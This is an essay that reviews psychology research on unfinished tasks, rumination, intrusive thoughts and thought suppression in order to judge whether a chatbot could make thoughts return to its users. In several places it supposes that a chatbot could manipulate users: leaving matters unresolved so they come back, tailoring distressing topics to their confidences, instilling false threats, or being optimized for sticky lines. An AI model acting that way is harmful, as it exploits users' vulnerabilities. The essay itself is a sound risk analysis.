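Experiments are better evidence of cause, and some have changed how unfinished a task feels without anyone completing it. According to Simply Psychology's account of the best known, by Masicampo and Baumeister (2011), keeping an unfulfilled goal in mind led to more intrusive thoughts and worse performance on unrelated tasks that demanded attention. Most of this interference disappeared when people made a specific plan for reaching the goal, although they were no closer to it. If the result holds, thoughts about an unfinished task come back because the person hasn't decided what to do about it, and Lewin was wrong that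 only completion releases the tension. However, several strands of the wider research programme behind these experiments have had replication problems, according to Simply Psychology.

Later research has tried planning in workplaces. In *A field experiment on the effects of weekly planning behaviour* (Uhlig, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023), employees set goals at the start of the week, planned the steps and thought about what might go wrong. The 208 participants made 947 weekly entries. Planning reduced both rumination after work and the number of unfinished tasks, so people may have ruminated less simply because they got more done. Weigelt and Syrek mention another intervention in which making plans before leaving work helped employees who were highly involved in their jobs, who probably had the most to gain.

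*Categorizing tasks around a break reduces rumination and improves task performance* (Chae, Woolley and Sharif, 2025) comes closer to isolating the feeling of incompleteness. In its experiments, people did word searches or physical exercises with a break partway through. Some learned to see the break as falling between two separate tasks, and others as falling in the middle of one. The work and the break were identical, but the first group had fewer negative thoughts about the work during the break. In a word-search experiment, they also did better afterwards. The benefit to performance depended on the kind of break, and the researchers expected it to be weaker when an interactive video occupied people's attention than when they watched a scenic one.

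The experiments by Chae and colleagues are the most relevant of this research to chatbots, because a few words from someone else changed how often a thought returned. A chatbot could presumably make a thought return more or less often by presenting the end of a conversation as a pause or a stopping point. But the thoughts in these experiments came during a short break and concerned a task that people were about to resume, and the results give no evidence that they would have lasted until the evening.

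### Questions without answers

A reader with an unanswered question, unlike one with an unfinished task, may have nothing to do except wait. In the standard account, which the economist George Loewenstein offered in 1994, curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Following a murder trial for a week, for example, makes people curious about a verdict they would otherwise never have thought about. A writer can therefore create curiosity by telling readers enough to make them aware of the gap and then withholding the rest. Cliffhangers and quiz questions work this way.

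Curiosity can be intense, but Loewenstein also described it as transient. When something else takes a person's attention, they stop noticing the gap in their knowledge and the curiosity may fade. His account predicts that people will want the answer while they are thinking about the question, but it does not by itself predict that the question will come back after their attention has moved on.

Experiments with interrupted messages have mostly measured memory. Simply Psychology describes a 1972 study in which viewers saw some commercials whole and others cut short. The first trial found little difference, but a more tightly controlled one found that people remembered the interrupted commercials better. In a 2014 study of Japanese school trips, students who heard a deliberately incomplete lecture later answered quiz questions more accurately than students who heard the full version. The incomplete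 lecture might have made students pay closer attention on the trip, which would improve their answers even if they never thought about the missing material in the meantime.

To find out whether withheld answers cause recurring thoughts, researchers would have to give two groups the same story, withhold the ending from one, and ask both at intervals over the next day what was on their minds. Hyman and colleagues came close to this design when they cut songs short, and they found no effect. Their result is only weak evidence that cliffhangers don't cause recurring thoughts, because a listener who knows a song can supply the rest, while a reader usually can't supply the end of a story.

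### What a reply that leaves something open could do

The most predictable effect is that people would return to the conversation. Research on resuming unfinished tasks gives some reason to expect that more users would come back if a chatbot broke off a story, or hinted at something untold as they said goodbye, than if it had finished. But a notification or the sight of the app might bring them back even if they hadn't thought about the story since.

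If what is left unresolved is trivial, such as a riddle or the ending of an invented story, most readers will probably think about it a few times at most and then forget it. This inference rests on short laboratory studies and Loewenstein's account of curiosity, and it would support only the weak version of the claim.

Unfinished matters in the reader's own life are more worrying. The diary studies followed people who cared about the outcome and often felt they had fallen short, and their unpleasant thoughts lasted through a weekend. A chatbot could connect its reply to such a concern by raising a doubt about how someone handled a problem at work and leaving that doubt unresolved. In a reader who is already worried, this might produce the middle version, an unwelcome thought that returns over several days. No study cited here has tested this, though, and much of the effect would depend on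 what was already going on in the reader's life.

In Weigelt and Syrek's study, progress helped, so returning to the chatbot should bring relief if the second conversation answers the user's doubt, but not if it raises a new one. The planning experiments also suggest a fairly easy precaution. When a conversation has to end with something unresolved, the chatbot can help the user decide what to do next and when.

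## Rumination, worry and their effects on the body

People ruminate about a break-up or a friend's remark as well as unfinished work, and they worry about things like next week's medical test. Stade and Ruscio (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Worry and Rumination*, analysed 719 results from 69,305 people and found that those who worry a lot also tend to ruminate a lot. Both are unpleasant and can go on for hours, so they are more likely than an earworm to do harm. How easily a text can set off either one depends partly on why people ruminate.

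### Three accounts of why people ruminate

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed in 1991 that rumination is a response style, a habitual way of responding to low mood. Some people who feel sad go for a run, while others sit and ask themselves why they feel this way. On this account, a text can contribute to rumination mainly by lowering the reader's mood, and whether the reader then ruminates depends on their habits. The same discouraging reply might annoy most readers for a minute and leave a few brooding all evening.

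Leonard Martin and Abraham Tesser theorised that people ruminate when they notice too little progress towards a goal, and continue until they make progress or give the goal up (Michel-Kröhler, Wessa and Berti, 2023, *Experimental induction of state rumination*). This resembles Lewin's idea of a tension that lasts until a task is done. The theory implies that a text could make almost anyone ruminate by drawing attention to slow progress towards a goal, but only if the reader cares about that goal. For example, a remark about slow promotion would have little effect on someone who is happily retired.

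Edward Watkins emphasizes how people think more than what they think about. He treats rumination as a habit of abstract thinking, in which someone asks "Why do I always fail?" rather than "What went wrong on Tuesday, and what could I try next?" Abstract questions prolong distress because the answers give the person nothing to do. This account allows the largest role for a text's wording, since two replies about the same problem could prompt quite different kinds of thinking. If it is right, a chatbot could also strengthen the habit by leading someone into abstract questions every evening, although this is conjecture.

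The three accounts are compatible. For example, a depressed person presumably wants to feel better, and failing to do so is a lack of progress towards a goal. But the accounts differ in what an outsider would need to know about a person to make them ruminate. Lowering someone's mood may require no knowledge of them, whereas pointing to a gap in their progress requires knowing what they want.

### The standard induction and who it affects

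Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow devised the rumination induction that many researchers still use or adapt. Participants spend eight minutes on 45 prompts that direct their attention inward, for example to their physical sensations or the meaning of their feelings. According to *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination*, a review of rumination research, the prompts are deliberately neutral. Nolen-Hoeksema expected people who already felt low to supply the negative thoughts themselves.

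Experiments have mostly supported her view. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) put people with many or few depressive symptoms into a good or a bad mood and then had them ruminate. Afterwards, everyone's mood had returned to its original level. So rumination didn't worsen the mood of people with few symptoms, or even prolong the bad mood the researchers had induced.

The induction also fails fairly easily. In *Rumination Versus Distraction*, researchers tried it on 135 pairs of friends, and it made no difference to mood or rumination when a friend was in the room. People usually talk to a chatbot alone, though it is unclear whether the chatbot itself counts as company. In *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity*, a study of fewer than fifty people, the induction again changed neither mood nor rumination. A pilot study of 86 people, *Comparison of state rumination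 induction procedures and effects*, had no significant results either. In interviews, some of its participants said they ruminated because of a sad memory that mattered to them, or because they had felt low beforehand.

On this evidence, the standard induction does not lower mood in people who were not already low. This finding may not apply to text written to upset readers, because the induction uses neutral wording and the writer of such text would have no reason to.

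Dwelling on a real problem has a clearer effect. Michel-Kröhler and colleagues ran four experiments with 468 people, excluding anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder or past trauma. The results were mixed, but those of the last and largest experiment, with 205 people, were fairly clear. Participants spent five or ten minutes thinking about an unresolved personal problem, thinking about a resolved one, or doing a neutral task. Mood fell in those who thought about an unresolved problem and rose slightly in those who did the neutral task.

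The effect of unresolved problems on repetitive thinking was smaller than the comparison between groups suggests. On a seven-point scale of unwanted, repetitive thoughts, scores rose from 3.8 to 4.2 among people with an unresolved problem and fell from 3.6 to 2.8 among those given the neutral task. About two-thirds of the difference between these changes came from the neutral task, which seems to have distracted people from whatever was bothering them. When asked afterwards how hard it was to stop thinking about the problem, people with unresolved and resolved problems gave similar answers.

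The drop in mood also seems brief. In *Short-term affective consequences of specificity of rumination about unresolved personal goals*, people felt worse after focusing on an unresolved goal but recovered during a 30-minute task.

### Thoughts that return after a problem or a setback

Most experiments that induce rumination tell people to ruminate, so they can't show whether a thought comes back by itself. Roberts, Watkins and Wills tested whether it does with 39 students in *Cueing an unresolved personal goal causes persistent ruminative self-focus*. About half the students chose an unresolved personal problem and the rest chose a resolved one, and a ten-minute recording guided them in thinking about it. They then did a dull task for 50 minutes, pressing a key as words appeared on a screen. At irregular intervals the task paused and they reported what had just been on their minds.

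Students with an unresolved problem were thinking about it at 17.5% of these interruptions, compared with 3.4% for students with a resolved one. The difference lasted into the final quarter of the task, so the thoughts recurred unprompted for most of an hour. However, the two groups reported similar levels of sadness and tension throughout, which suggests that the thoughts were not especially distressing.

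The effect was much larger among students who tended to ruminate. Having an unresolved problem added about 19 reports of thinking about it among students one standard deviation above the average for rumination. Among those one standard deviation below, it added about three, which was not distinguishable from zero. The contrast was sharper for brooding in particular, with 22 extra reports among students who brooded a lot and none among those who brooded little. A sample of 39 could be too small to detect a moderate effect on people who seldom brood, but the pattern fits Nolen-Hoeksema's account well.

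Roberts and colleagues also did not include a third group of students who had an unresolved problem but heard nothing about it. That comparison matters for chatbots because it would help show how many thoughts the recording added. The students with unresolved problems had chosen something that was already bothering them, and they said they had thought about it far more during the previous week than the others had about theirs. Some of those thoughts would presumably have come up during a dull task anyway.

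Stressful experiences can set off rumination too. In *Rumination Out Loud?*, a stress induction increased rumination by 0.76 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Habitual ruminators reported more rumination than other participants.

Criticism can have the same effect if it is unpleasant enough. In *Ever at the ready for events that never happen*, Brosschot (2017) recalls an experiment in which psychology students tried to anger participants by making snide remarks while they worked on a difficult puzzle. This did not work at first because the students were too friendly. When they finally angered one participant, that person complained to the faculty. A mildly critical reply from a chatbot may well bother people less than a snide remark from a friendly student.

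### What repetitive thinking does to the body

Jos Brosschot, William Gerin and Julian Thayer proposed in *The perseverative cognition hypothesis* (2006) that worry and rumination prolong the body's response to stress. A five-minute argument can keep a person's blood pressure up all afternoon if they keep replaying it. Dreading an argument can have the same effect before it begins. If the hypothesis is right, an upsetting text's effect on the body depends more on how long the reader thinks about it than on how long it takes to read.

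Larsen and Christenfeld (2009), in *Cardiovascular Disease and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, describe two experiments that led to this idea. In the first, researchers compared physical exercise with mental arithmetic done under harassment. Both raised blood pressure and heart rate sharply, but people recovered more slowly from the arithmetic. In the second, everyone did the arithmetic under harassment, then half sat quietly and half had a distraction. Blood pressure soon returned to normal in the distracted group but stayed high in the others. Both groups had gone through the same harassment, so what they did with their minds afterwards must have made the difference.

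Outside the laboratory, the effects can last for hours. Brosschot describes a study in which more than 100 teachers wore heart monitors and recorded when they were worrying. Their heart activity stayed raised for an average of two hours after they reported that they had stopped. In another study, researchers told some students at bedtime that they would have to give a speech at eight the next morning. Those students' heart activity stayed high all night, while it fell as usual in students who were not told to expect a speech.

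The speech study is the closest of these to a case of text causing lasting worry, because a single announcement affected people for a whole night, even though the researchers hadn't selected them for anxiety. But the announcement was about something that was going to happen to them. A chatbot could perhaps have the same effect by convincing someone of a false threat, at least until the person learned it was false.

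Meta-analyses show that these effects are real but mostly modest. *Perseverative Cognition and Health Behaviors* (Clancy, Prestwich and colleagues, 2016) summarizes one that covered sixty studies of healthy people. In its experiments, worry and rumination raised systolic blood pressure by 0.45 standard deviations, diastolic by 0.51, the stress hormone cortisol by 0.36 and heart rate by 0.28.

The evidence on heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, is harder to interpret. Low variability usually means that the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, has less influence. In 2026 Chung Lim, Emily Mueller and William O'Brien published six meta-analyses of 60 results from 28 studies in *Perseverative Cognition and vagally mediated heart rate variability in laboratory studies*. People who worried or ruminated more had lower variability at rest, with an effect of 0.46. When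 the same people were compared at different times, variability was lower with more worry or rumination, with effects of 0.22 during the stressful part of an experiment and 0.19 during recovery. Comparisons between separate groups found no significant effects.

The largest of these effects is the least useful for judging cause. Williams and colleagues regard low heart rate variability at rest as a sign that someone is prone to rumination, in which case it would be present before the person read any upsetting text. The effects within the same person are better evidence. They may also be easier to detect, because large differences between people in heart rate variability can hide a small effect when researchers compare groups. But changes in breathing or posture can also affect variability. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, warn that this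 is a particular problem when people go from speaking to sitting quietly, as they often do at the end of a stress experiment.

The evidence is weakest for recovery, which matters most to the hypothesis. In an earlier draft based on 24 articles, Lim, Mueller and O'Brien (2024) reported the reverse pattern, with a significant recovery effect of 0.44 between people and none within them. The result changed this much when a few studies were added, so it is not yet dependable. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

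Rumination may also change how the body responds to another stressful event the next day. In one experiment, researchers put 91 healthy people through a stressful social test on two consecutive days. People normally react less the second time, but those the researchers had asked to ruminate between the tests had cortisol and heart rate responses as strong as on the first day.

This evidence doesn't show that an evening of brooding damages anyone's health. Brosschot considers short stress responses virtually harmless for most people, and thinks the damage comes from those that last many hours a day for months or years. The best evidence for such damage is observational. In a study that Larsen and Christenfeld describe, researchers followed 1,758 healthy men for 20 years, and those who worried most about social conditions had about a 50% higher risk of coronary heart disease. Rumination could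 also affect health through behaviour such as drinking or smoking, but Clancy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between rumination and such behaviour, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in behaviour between people. The correlation for worry was close to zero. A chatbot would have to keep someone worrying for a very long time to do physical harm in these ways.

### Would knowing the reader's concerns be enough?

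People ruminate mostly about their own concerns, so a fixed text that reaches everyone will miss most of those concerns. A chatbot might avoid this problem by tailoring its text to what each user had confided.

There is good evidence that personal content induces rumination and worry more effectively than standard prompts. Kim and Newman (2026) compared the two in *Development and validation of experimental induction tasks for worry and rumination*, an experiment with 355 students. On a scale from 0 to 8, two minutes on a personal topic raised rumination from 1.3 to 5.7, while eight minutes of standard prompts raised it from 1.2 to 2.7. Other students either worried about their own problems or read a list of common worries. The personal method also raised worry more, but by a smaller margin.

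Students with few symptoms of anxiety or depression responded to the personal topics about as strongly as those with more symptoms. This is the best evidence that, at least for two minutes, the right topic can make almost anyone ruminate, not just vulnerable people.

But the students supplied the topics themselves. They each thought of five and tried them out, and the researchers kept only those that had already produced strong rumination. A chatbot would have to guess such topics from what a user had told it, though some users tell it a great deal. The students also knew what the researchers wanted, because they had heard a definition of rumination and deliberately thought about something that fitted it before rating how much they were ruminating. Kim and Newman argue that such expectations can't explain everything, because students rated worry and rumination separately and the two ratings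 changed differently. This only partly answers the objection, since the students had heard definitions of both and could tell which one was supposed to rise.

Kim and Newman took their ratings straight after the exercise, so their results concern whether people can start ruminating on request. Roberts and colleagues measured whether the thoughts came back during another task. Every student in Roberts's experiment also had a personal topic, yet the habit of brooding made a large difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that personalization could get most readers to dwell on a problem for a few minutes, but that whether they are still thinking about it an hour later depends much more on the reader. This reading is tentative because the studies used different measures.

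The second premise, that content matters more than the person's history, therefore looks doubtful for rumination, even when the content is personal. A text can bring up one concern rather than another and, if Watkins is right, encourage a more or less harmful way of thinking about it. But the reader must already have the concern, and probably the habit of returning to it. The third premise, about duration and harm, is stronger for people who already have both. A reply that reminded them of a painful problem could plausibly cause several bad evenings, which would be enough for the middle version of the claim. These experiments found nothing close to the weeks of distress in most readers that the strong version requires.

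Personalization also makes a chatbot's influence harder to establish. The problem most likely to keep someone awake is usually one that already does, so topics well tailored to a user would often be ones they were going to think about anyway. Someone who lies awake over a divorce after discussing it with a chatbot might have slept just as badly, or worse, without the conversation.

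## Intrusive thoughts and the attempt to suppress them

People can have intrusive thoughts without an unresolved problem to dwell on. Someone in good spirits can suddenly imagine dropping a friend's baby, or wonder on the bus whether the oven is still on. If a text could cause such thoughts, or make people more aware of the ones they already have, it might affect readers who seldom ruminate.

### How common intrusive thoughts are

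In 1978, Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva published the classic study of intrusive thoughts in the general population. *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* recounts that 99 of their 124 non-clinical participants had repetitive, unwanted thoughts of the kind that trouble people with OCD. These participants generally found the thoughts easy to dismiss.

A later and larger study, *Part 1-You can run but you can't hide* (2013), found an even higher figure. Adam Radomsky and his colleagues interviewed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, and 93.6% had experienced at least one intrusion in the previous three months. Doubts were the most common kind, and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common.

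With figures this high, a person who has an intrusive thought after reading a chatbot's reply might well have had one anyway. The figures also mean that a chatbot could do harm without causing new thoughts, by changing how people react to the ones they already have. Doubts are a particular concern because a text can raise one in a few words.

### How an ordinary thought becomes an obsession

Rachman and de Silva also gave clinicians a mixed list of obsessions and asked which came from patients. The clinicians recognized most of the non-clinical obsessions but were poor at identifying the patients' obsessions. Many psychologists concluded that the content is the same in both groups. However, clinicians with no skill could have produced the same pattern by calling nearly everything non-clinical. *Abnormal and normal obsessions* (2007) reanalysed the data and found that psychologists could tell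 the two kinds apart better than chance, so the content probably differs somewhat.

The groups differed more clearly in how they experienced the thoughts. Patients' obsessions lasted longer, came more often, and were more intense and harder to dismiss. In the cognitive account of OCD, this difference comes mainly from how people interpret the thought. Radomsky said in a statement quoted by HuffPost (2014) that most people who think of jumping off a metro platform would call the thought strange or silly, whereas a person with OCD may worry that it means they are suicidal. Salkovskis, Richards and Forrester emphasize responsibility in *The Relationship Between Obsessional Problems and Intrusive Thoughts*. In their version, the trouble starts when someone takes the thought as a sign that they will be to blame for some harm.

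Suppose a new father imagines dropping his baby and decides that the thought makes him dangerous. He tries to push it away, silently repeats a phrase to cancel it (clinicians call this neutralizing) and lets his partner carry the baby downstairs. He feels better, so he does the same next time. The baby is never hurt, and he credits his precautions, so he never finds out that the thought was harmless. He also starts watching for the thought, so he notices it more.

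Much of the evidence for this account is correlational. In *Relationships between thought-action fusion, thought suppression, and obsessive-compulsive symptoms*, Rassin, Muris and colleagues (2000) gave questionnaires to 173 students. The answers were consistent with a sequence in which beliefs about the power of thoughts lead to suppression, which leads to symptoms, but correlational data can't establish the order of events. *The Mediating Role of Misinterpretations and Neutralizing Responses to Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts* tested a similar sequence and found that the frequency of intrusions predicted symptoms directly, which suggests that frequency matters as well as interpretation.

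A study of expectant couples gives better evidence on whether such beliefs come before symptoms. Jonathan Abramowitz and three colleagues asked couples in the last three months of pregnancy about their beliefs. Parents who believed more strongly that thinking about harm to others makes that harm more likely had more obsessive-compulsive symptoms after the birth.

### Trying not to think of something

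If trying to suppress a thought keeps it going, a text might make a thought persist by telling readers to avoid it. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and his colleagues tested suppression by asking people not to think of a white bear. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the usual design. Participants spend several minutes in a laboratory and signal whenever they think of the bear. One group tries to suppress the thought for part of that time, and afterwards everyone may think about anything. If the suppressors then think of the bear more than the others do, researchers call it a rebound.

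Wegner proposed that suppression involves two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has come back, which keeps the thought close to mind. When the person stops making the effort or needs it for something else, the checking continues and the thought returns.

The rebound now looks small and may not exist. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies and found a rebound of 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who suppressed the thoughts would have more of them than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 55% of the time. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero, although Wang and colleagues caution that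 the correction is less reliable when results vary as much as these do. Niczyporuk points out that 46% of the comparisons in Wang and colleagues' data went in the opposite direction, close to what chance alone would produce.

People mostly succeed at suppressing a thought while they are trying to. Suppressors scored 1.38 standard deviations lower than the comparison group on measures of the thought, though this overstates the effect of suppression because the comparison group was told to concentrate on the thought. When participants also had to do something demanding, such as memorize a string of digits, suppressors scored 0.34 standard deviations higher. But the studies that found this reversal used indirect measures rather than people's own reports, so the thought may have become more accessible without entering awareness more often.

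Wegner's instructions were also odd. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* notes that he asked people to avoid the thought and ring a bell whenever it came, without saying how to avoid it. Having to report a thought reminds people of it, which may also help explain why every participant in Beaman's experiment thought of the tune they were trying to suppress.

Another line of research suggests that suppression can weaken a memory. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try not to think of the second. Later they remember the suppressed words worse than words they neither practised nor suppressed, a result that Niczyporuk considers well replicated in healthy people. PsyPost's *Rethinking thought suppression* describes an experiment with more upsetting material, in which people practised suppressing thoughts about negative events in their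 own lives. The thoughts became less vivid and upsetting, and they did not rebound.

However, *Thought suppression induces intrusion in naturally occurring negative intrusive thoughts*, by Salkovskis and Campbell, found that when people without a disorder were asked to suppress intrusive thoughts they already had, those thoughts could become more frequent. Suppression might therefore backfire more with a thought that matters to the person than with the thought of a white bear. But *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, an earlier meta-analysis, did not find larger rebounds in people with clinical diagnoses, though it included only a few studies of patients.

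Suppression is therefore a weaker part of the cognitive account than it once seemed. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, suggests treating persistent unwanted thoughts as internal threats rather than failures of suppression. On this view, people keep returning to a thought for the same reason they keep glancing at a wasp in the room. A chatbot that told people not to think of something would probably bother them for a few minutes at most, unless they had reason to find the thought threatening.

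### Distressing films

Films leave recurring thoughts that last much longer. Researchers can't ethically expose people to real trauma, so they show healthy volunteers distressing footage, such as the aftermath of accidents, and ask them to keep a diary of any memories that come back uninvited. In one recent trial, *Comparing a new visuospatial intervention administered 3 days after a trauma film*, participants watched a film of just under 15 minutes in a dark room and were told to pay close attention and imagine themselves as bystanders.

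Most people have at least one such memory in the following week. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports an average of five to six across 16 studies with 458 participants. In *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, a drug trial that used the same method, 91% of participants had at least one, and the average was 3.5 over eight days.

The memories fade quickly. In the drug trial, their number fell by about 29% a day. At that rate, an average of roughly one memory per person on the first day would drop to about one for every ten people by the eighth. The memories that returned also became less vivid and less distressing over the week.

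The number of memories varied widely between people. One participant in the drug trial recorded 21, while 9% recorded none. In *Investigation of the impact of total sleep deprivation at home*, people who slept normally after the film had an average of 5.3 memories over six days, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few people had many memories and most had fewer than the average.

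It is hard to predict who those few will be. In the drug trial, neither symptoms of depression nor a general tendency to anxiety predicted how many memories people had, and worse mood predicted it only weakly. The trial had only about 77 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result contrasts with rumination, where the habit of brooding made a large difference, and it is some of the better evidence for the second premise, that content matters more than the person's history.

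Negative content also seems to come to mind more often than neutral content. In *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*, people watched either negative or neutral film clips and later reported how often they had thought about them during other tasks. The median answer was 5 for the negative clips and 2 for the neutral ones. In Moeck and colleagues' study of film music, by contrast, negative and positive pieces came to mind about equally often. Perhaps the music was too mild to make a difference, or scenes and tunes come back for different reasons.

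Among experiments on recurring thoughts, the film experiments come closest to the middle version of the claim. Far more than one in twenty viewers had recurring memories, and some had them several times a day. It is less clear whether the memories disrupted sleep or concentration. People who thought more about the negative clips tended to be worse at remembering to carry out an intention during the tasks, but the evidence for that link was weak. The films' effects fall well short of the strong version, which involves weeks of distress in most people.

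### Believing that a thought has consequences

A thought can also return because of what people believe about having it. Psychologists use the term thought-action fusion for the belief that thinking of something is equivalent to doing it. A person might feel that imagining a friend's accident makes the accident more likely, or is as bad as causing it.

Merckelbach, Spaan and colleagues (1999), in *Thought-action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, induced such a belief in 19 people by telling them that a fake brain-recording machine could detect the word "apple" in their thoughts, and that thinking of it might cause another person to receive an electric shock. A control group of 26 heard that the machine could pick up their thoughts, but that they were free to think of anything. After 15 minutes, the first group reported more thoughts of the word, more discomfort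 and more effort to resist than the control group. The first group also had a button that would supposedly prevent the shock, and pressed it after about half of the thoughts, which was in effect a small compulsion.

The word was equally harmless for both groups, so its content can't explain the difference. But the first group also had more reason to watch for the word and remember each time it came up, which could have raised their counts. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the story, and their results cover only 15 minutes.

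It isn't clear whether this works on everyone. People who already tended towards thought-action fusion did not react more strongly than the rest, which suggests that the story itself was enough. However, Myers and Wells (2013), in *An experimental manipulation of metacognition*, got a different result with 64 students. They used another fake recording and told some of the students that thoughts about drinking might set off an unpleasant noise. This led to more intrusions and discomfort among students with many obsessional symptoms. Students with few symptoms also tried harder to control their thoughts, but without a comparable increase in intrusions. The threat in the earlier experiment was to another person, which may be harder to dismiss than a noise, and both samples were small.

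A false belief about oneself can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 128 undergraduates, researchers falsely told some of them that they were likely to lose control of their behaviour. Those students became more anxious when they approached things that people with OCD typically fear, and recalled more unwanted intrusions during the session. This is closer to something a chatbot might do, because users ask chatbots to interpret their thoughts and feelings. If a chatbot told a user that a passing violent thought was a sign of something dark in their character, it would be offering the interpretation that, on the cognitive account, causes obsessions. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a model treats every disclosure as deeply significant.

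A thought may therefore stick because of what it depicts or because of what the person believes about having it. A film scene can return to someone who knows it poses no danger. The word "apple" became troublesome only because people believed a story about it, and the trouble should mostly end when they learn the story was false.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is the best-known text that supposedly harms people who think about it. A user called Roko posted this thought experiment in July 2010 on Less Wrong, a blog about reasoning and AI. Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done all they could to bring it about. If so, people who had never considered the idea would be safer than those who had.

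The name "basilisk" comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford used it in a 1988 science fiction story about an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Unlike that image, Roko's argument depends on belief, because it could trouble only someone who found it convincing.

Few people found Roko's argument convincing. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, other users objected at the time that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, because once it existed, punishing people for their past choices would use resources and achieve nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the blog, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He wrote at the time that he wanted, among other things, to spare people nightmares. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant of the argument might work.

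The documented distress is that of one person. In the original post, Roko mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organization, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. The nightmares came before the post, so the post can't have caused them. In a message that another user later published, the person said they had been anxious about a broader group of ideas, not the basilisk in particular, and that some of this anxiety predated their time at the institute. They said the anxiety had never amounted to a nervous breakdown, had faded, and had not been a problem for about a decade.

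Later retellings described breakdowns in several readers rather than nightmares in one person. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* refers to "serious psychological distress" in some people who had considered ideas of this kind, even though they were fairly sure the problem was silly. That is plausible, since people with OCD often know that their fears are irrational. But the article gives no numbers, and nobody seems to have surveyed readers. The ban made things worse by drawing attention to the argument and stopping the people who had rejected it from explaining why.

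By 2014 the idea had reached the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd*, so many people must have come across it. If it reliably caused lasting distress, we would expect more first-hand accounts than these, although people may keep such fears to themselves. The case is some evidence against the strong version of the claim, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot could do, because Roko wrote one fixed text with many unusual premises. A chatbot could choose a threat that fits what a particular user already believes, and answer objections as they arise.

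### Text compared with film

The results from distressing films may not apply to text, because the intrusions counted in the diaries are mostly images. *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention*, a trial with accident victims, asked participants to leave out general verbal thoughts, the kind one might expect a written reply to cause. In the drug trial, 206 of the 267 recorded intrusions were visual, but a film is bound to leave visual memories, so this is weak evidence about which kind of intrusion is more persistent.

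A vivid description can make readers picture a scene, and some of those pictures presumably come back. I expect they come back less often than film scenes do, because readers have to build the image themselves and can skim or stop. The volunteers who watched the films sat in the dark and were told to imagine being there. None of the studies cited here compares the same events in writing and on film, so the size of the difference is unknown. This uncertainty about text would not apply to an AI system that generates video.

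Text is better suited to conveying beliefs. The researchers in the fake-recording experiments needed only a machine and a short explanation, though they also had the authority of a laboratory. A chatbot would need similar trust from its users, and some probably do trust it that much. The effect would last only as long as the belief, and someone who doubted the claim could look it up or ask a friend.

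### What reduces intrusions

Most memories of a distressing film fade within a week on their own. For memories that persist after real trauma, researchers have developed short treatments based on visual tasks. The patient briefly recalls the memory and then plays a game such as Tetris, which requires picturing how shapes will fit together. In theory, the game and the remembered image compete for the same limited mental capacity, which weakens the image.

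*A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* reports a randomized trial with healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who had one guided session recorded a median of 4.5 intrusive memories in the following week, compared with 11 in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the treated group had roughly half as many. These memories came from real events, and even the treated group had about as many in a week as volunteers typically have after watching a film.

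Researchers are also testing whether such tasks work after a delay and whether the benefit lasts. In the trial with the 15-minute film, participants did a visual task three days after watching it, when the memory had had time to settle. *Reducing Intrusive Trauma Memories Using a Brief Mental Imagery Competing Task Intervention* followed women in Iceland for three months after treatment. It had no control group, so it can't fully separate the effect of the task from ordinary fading.

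Chewing gum seems to help with tunes stuck in the head because it occupies the inner voice. Visual tasks, similarly, would probably help less with a troubling sentence than with a troubling scene. If a thought persists because of a belief, correcting the belief is the more obvious remedy. In a 2002 experiment, Bonnie Zucker and her colleagues asked people to write a sentence designed to provoke thought-action fusion. Those who had first received a message explaining this kind of thinking were less anxious afterwards than those who had received a placebo message. In a later study, the researchers gave a three-hour workshop to people with mild obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Five months later, participants had fewer intrusive thoughts and compulsive habits than people on a waiting list, but those on the list knew they had not yet had any help, which may have affected the comparison.

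When a user confesses a disturbing thought, a chatbot could easily give the same explanation, that nearly everyone has such thoughts and that having one does not make it come true. It should probably do so once and then move on, because for some people with OCD who use chatbots, repeatedly asking for reassurance can become a compulsion.

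## Whether a model can be optimized for thoughts that return

In the experiments on earworms, rumination and intrusive thoughts, psychologists used their own judgment to choose the songs, films and problems. An optimizer would try many texts and keep whichever worked best, so it might find effects that no psychologist has thought to look for. It would need a way to measure whether the thoughts return, which is the fourth premise of the argument.

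### What an optimizer needs

An optimizer needs candidate outputs, a measured result for each, and a way to favour those with better results. Suppose a company wants the closing lines of its chatbot's bedtime stories to keep coming back to users' minds. A language model writes fifty closing lines, and the company shows each one to a different group of users and asks them the next day whether the line has come back to mind. The company keeps the few lines with the best results, has the model write variations on them, and repeats the test. It could also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make lines like the successful ones more likely.

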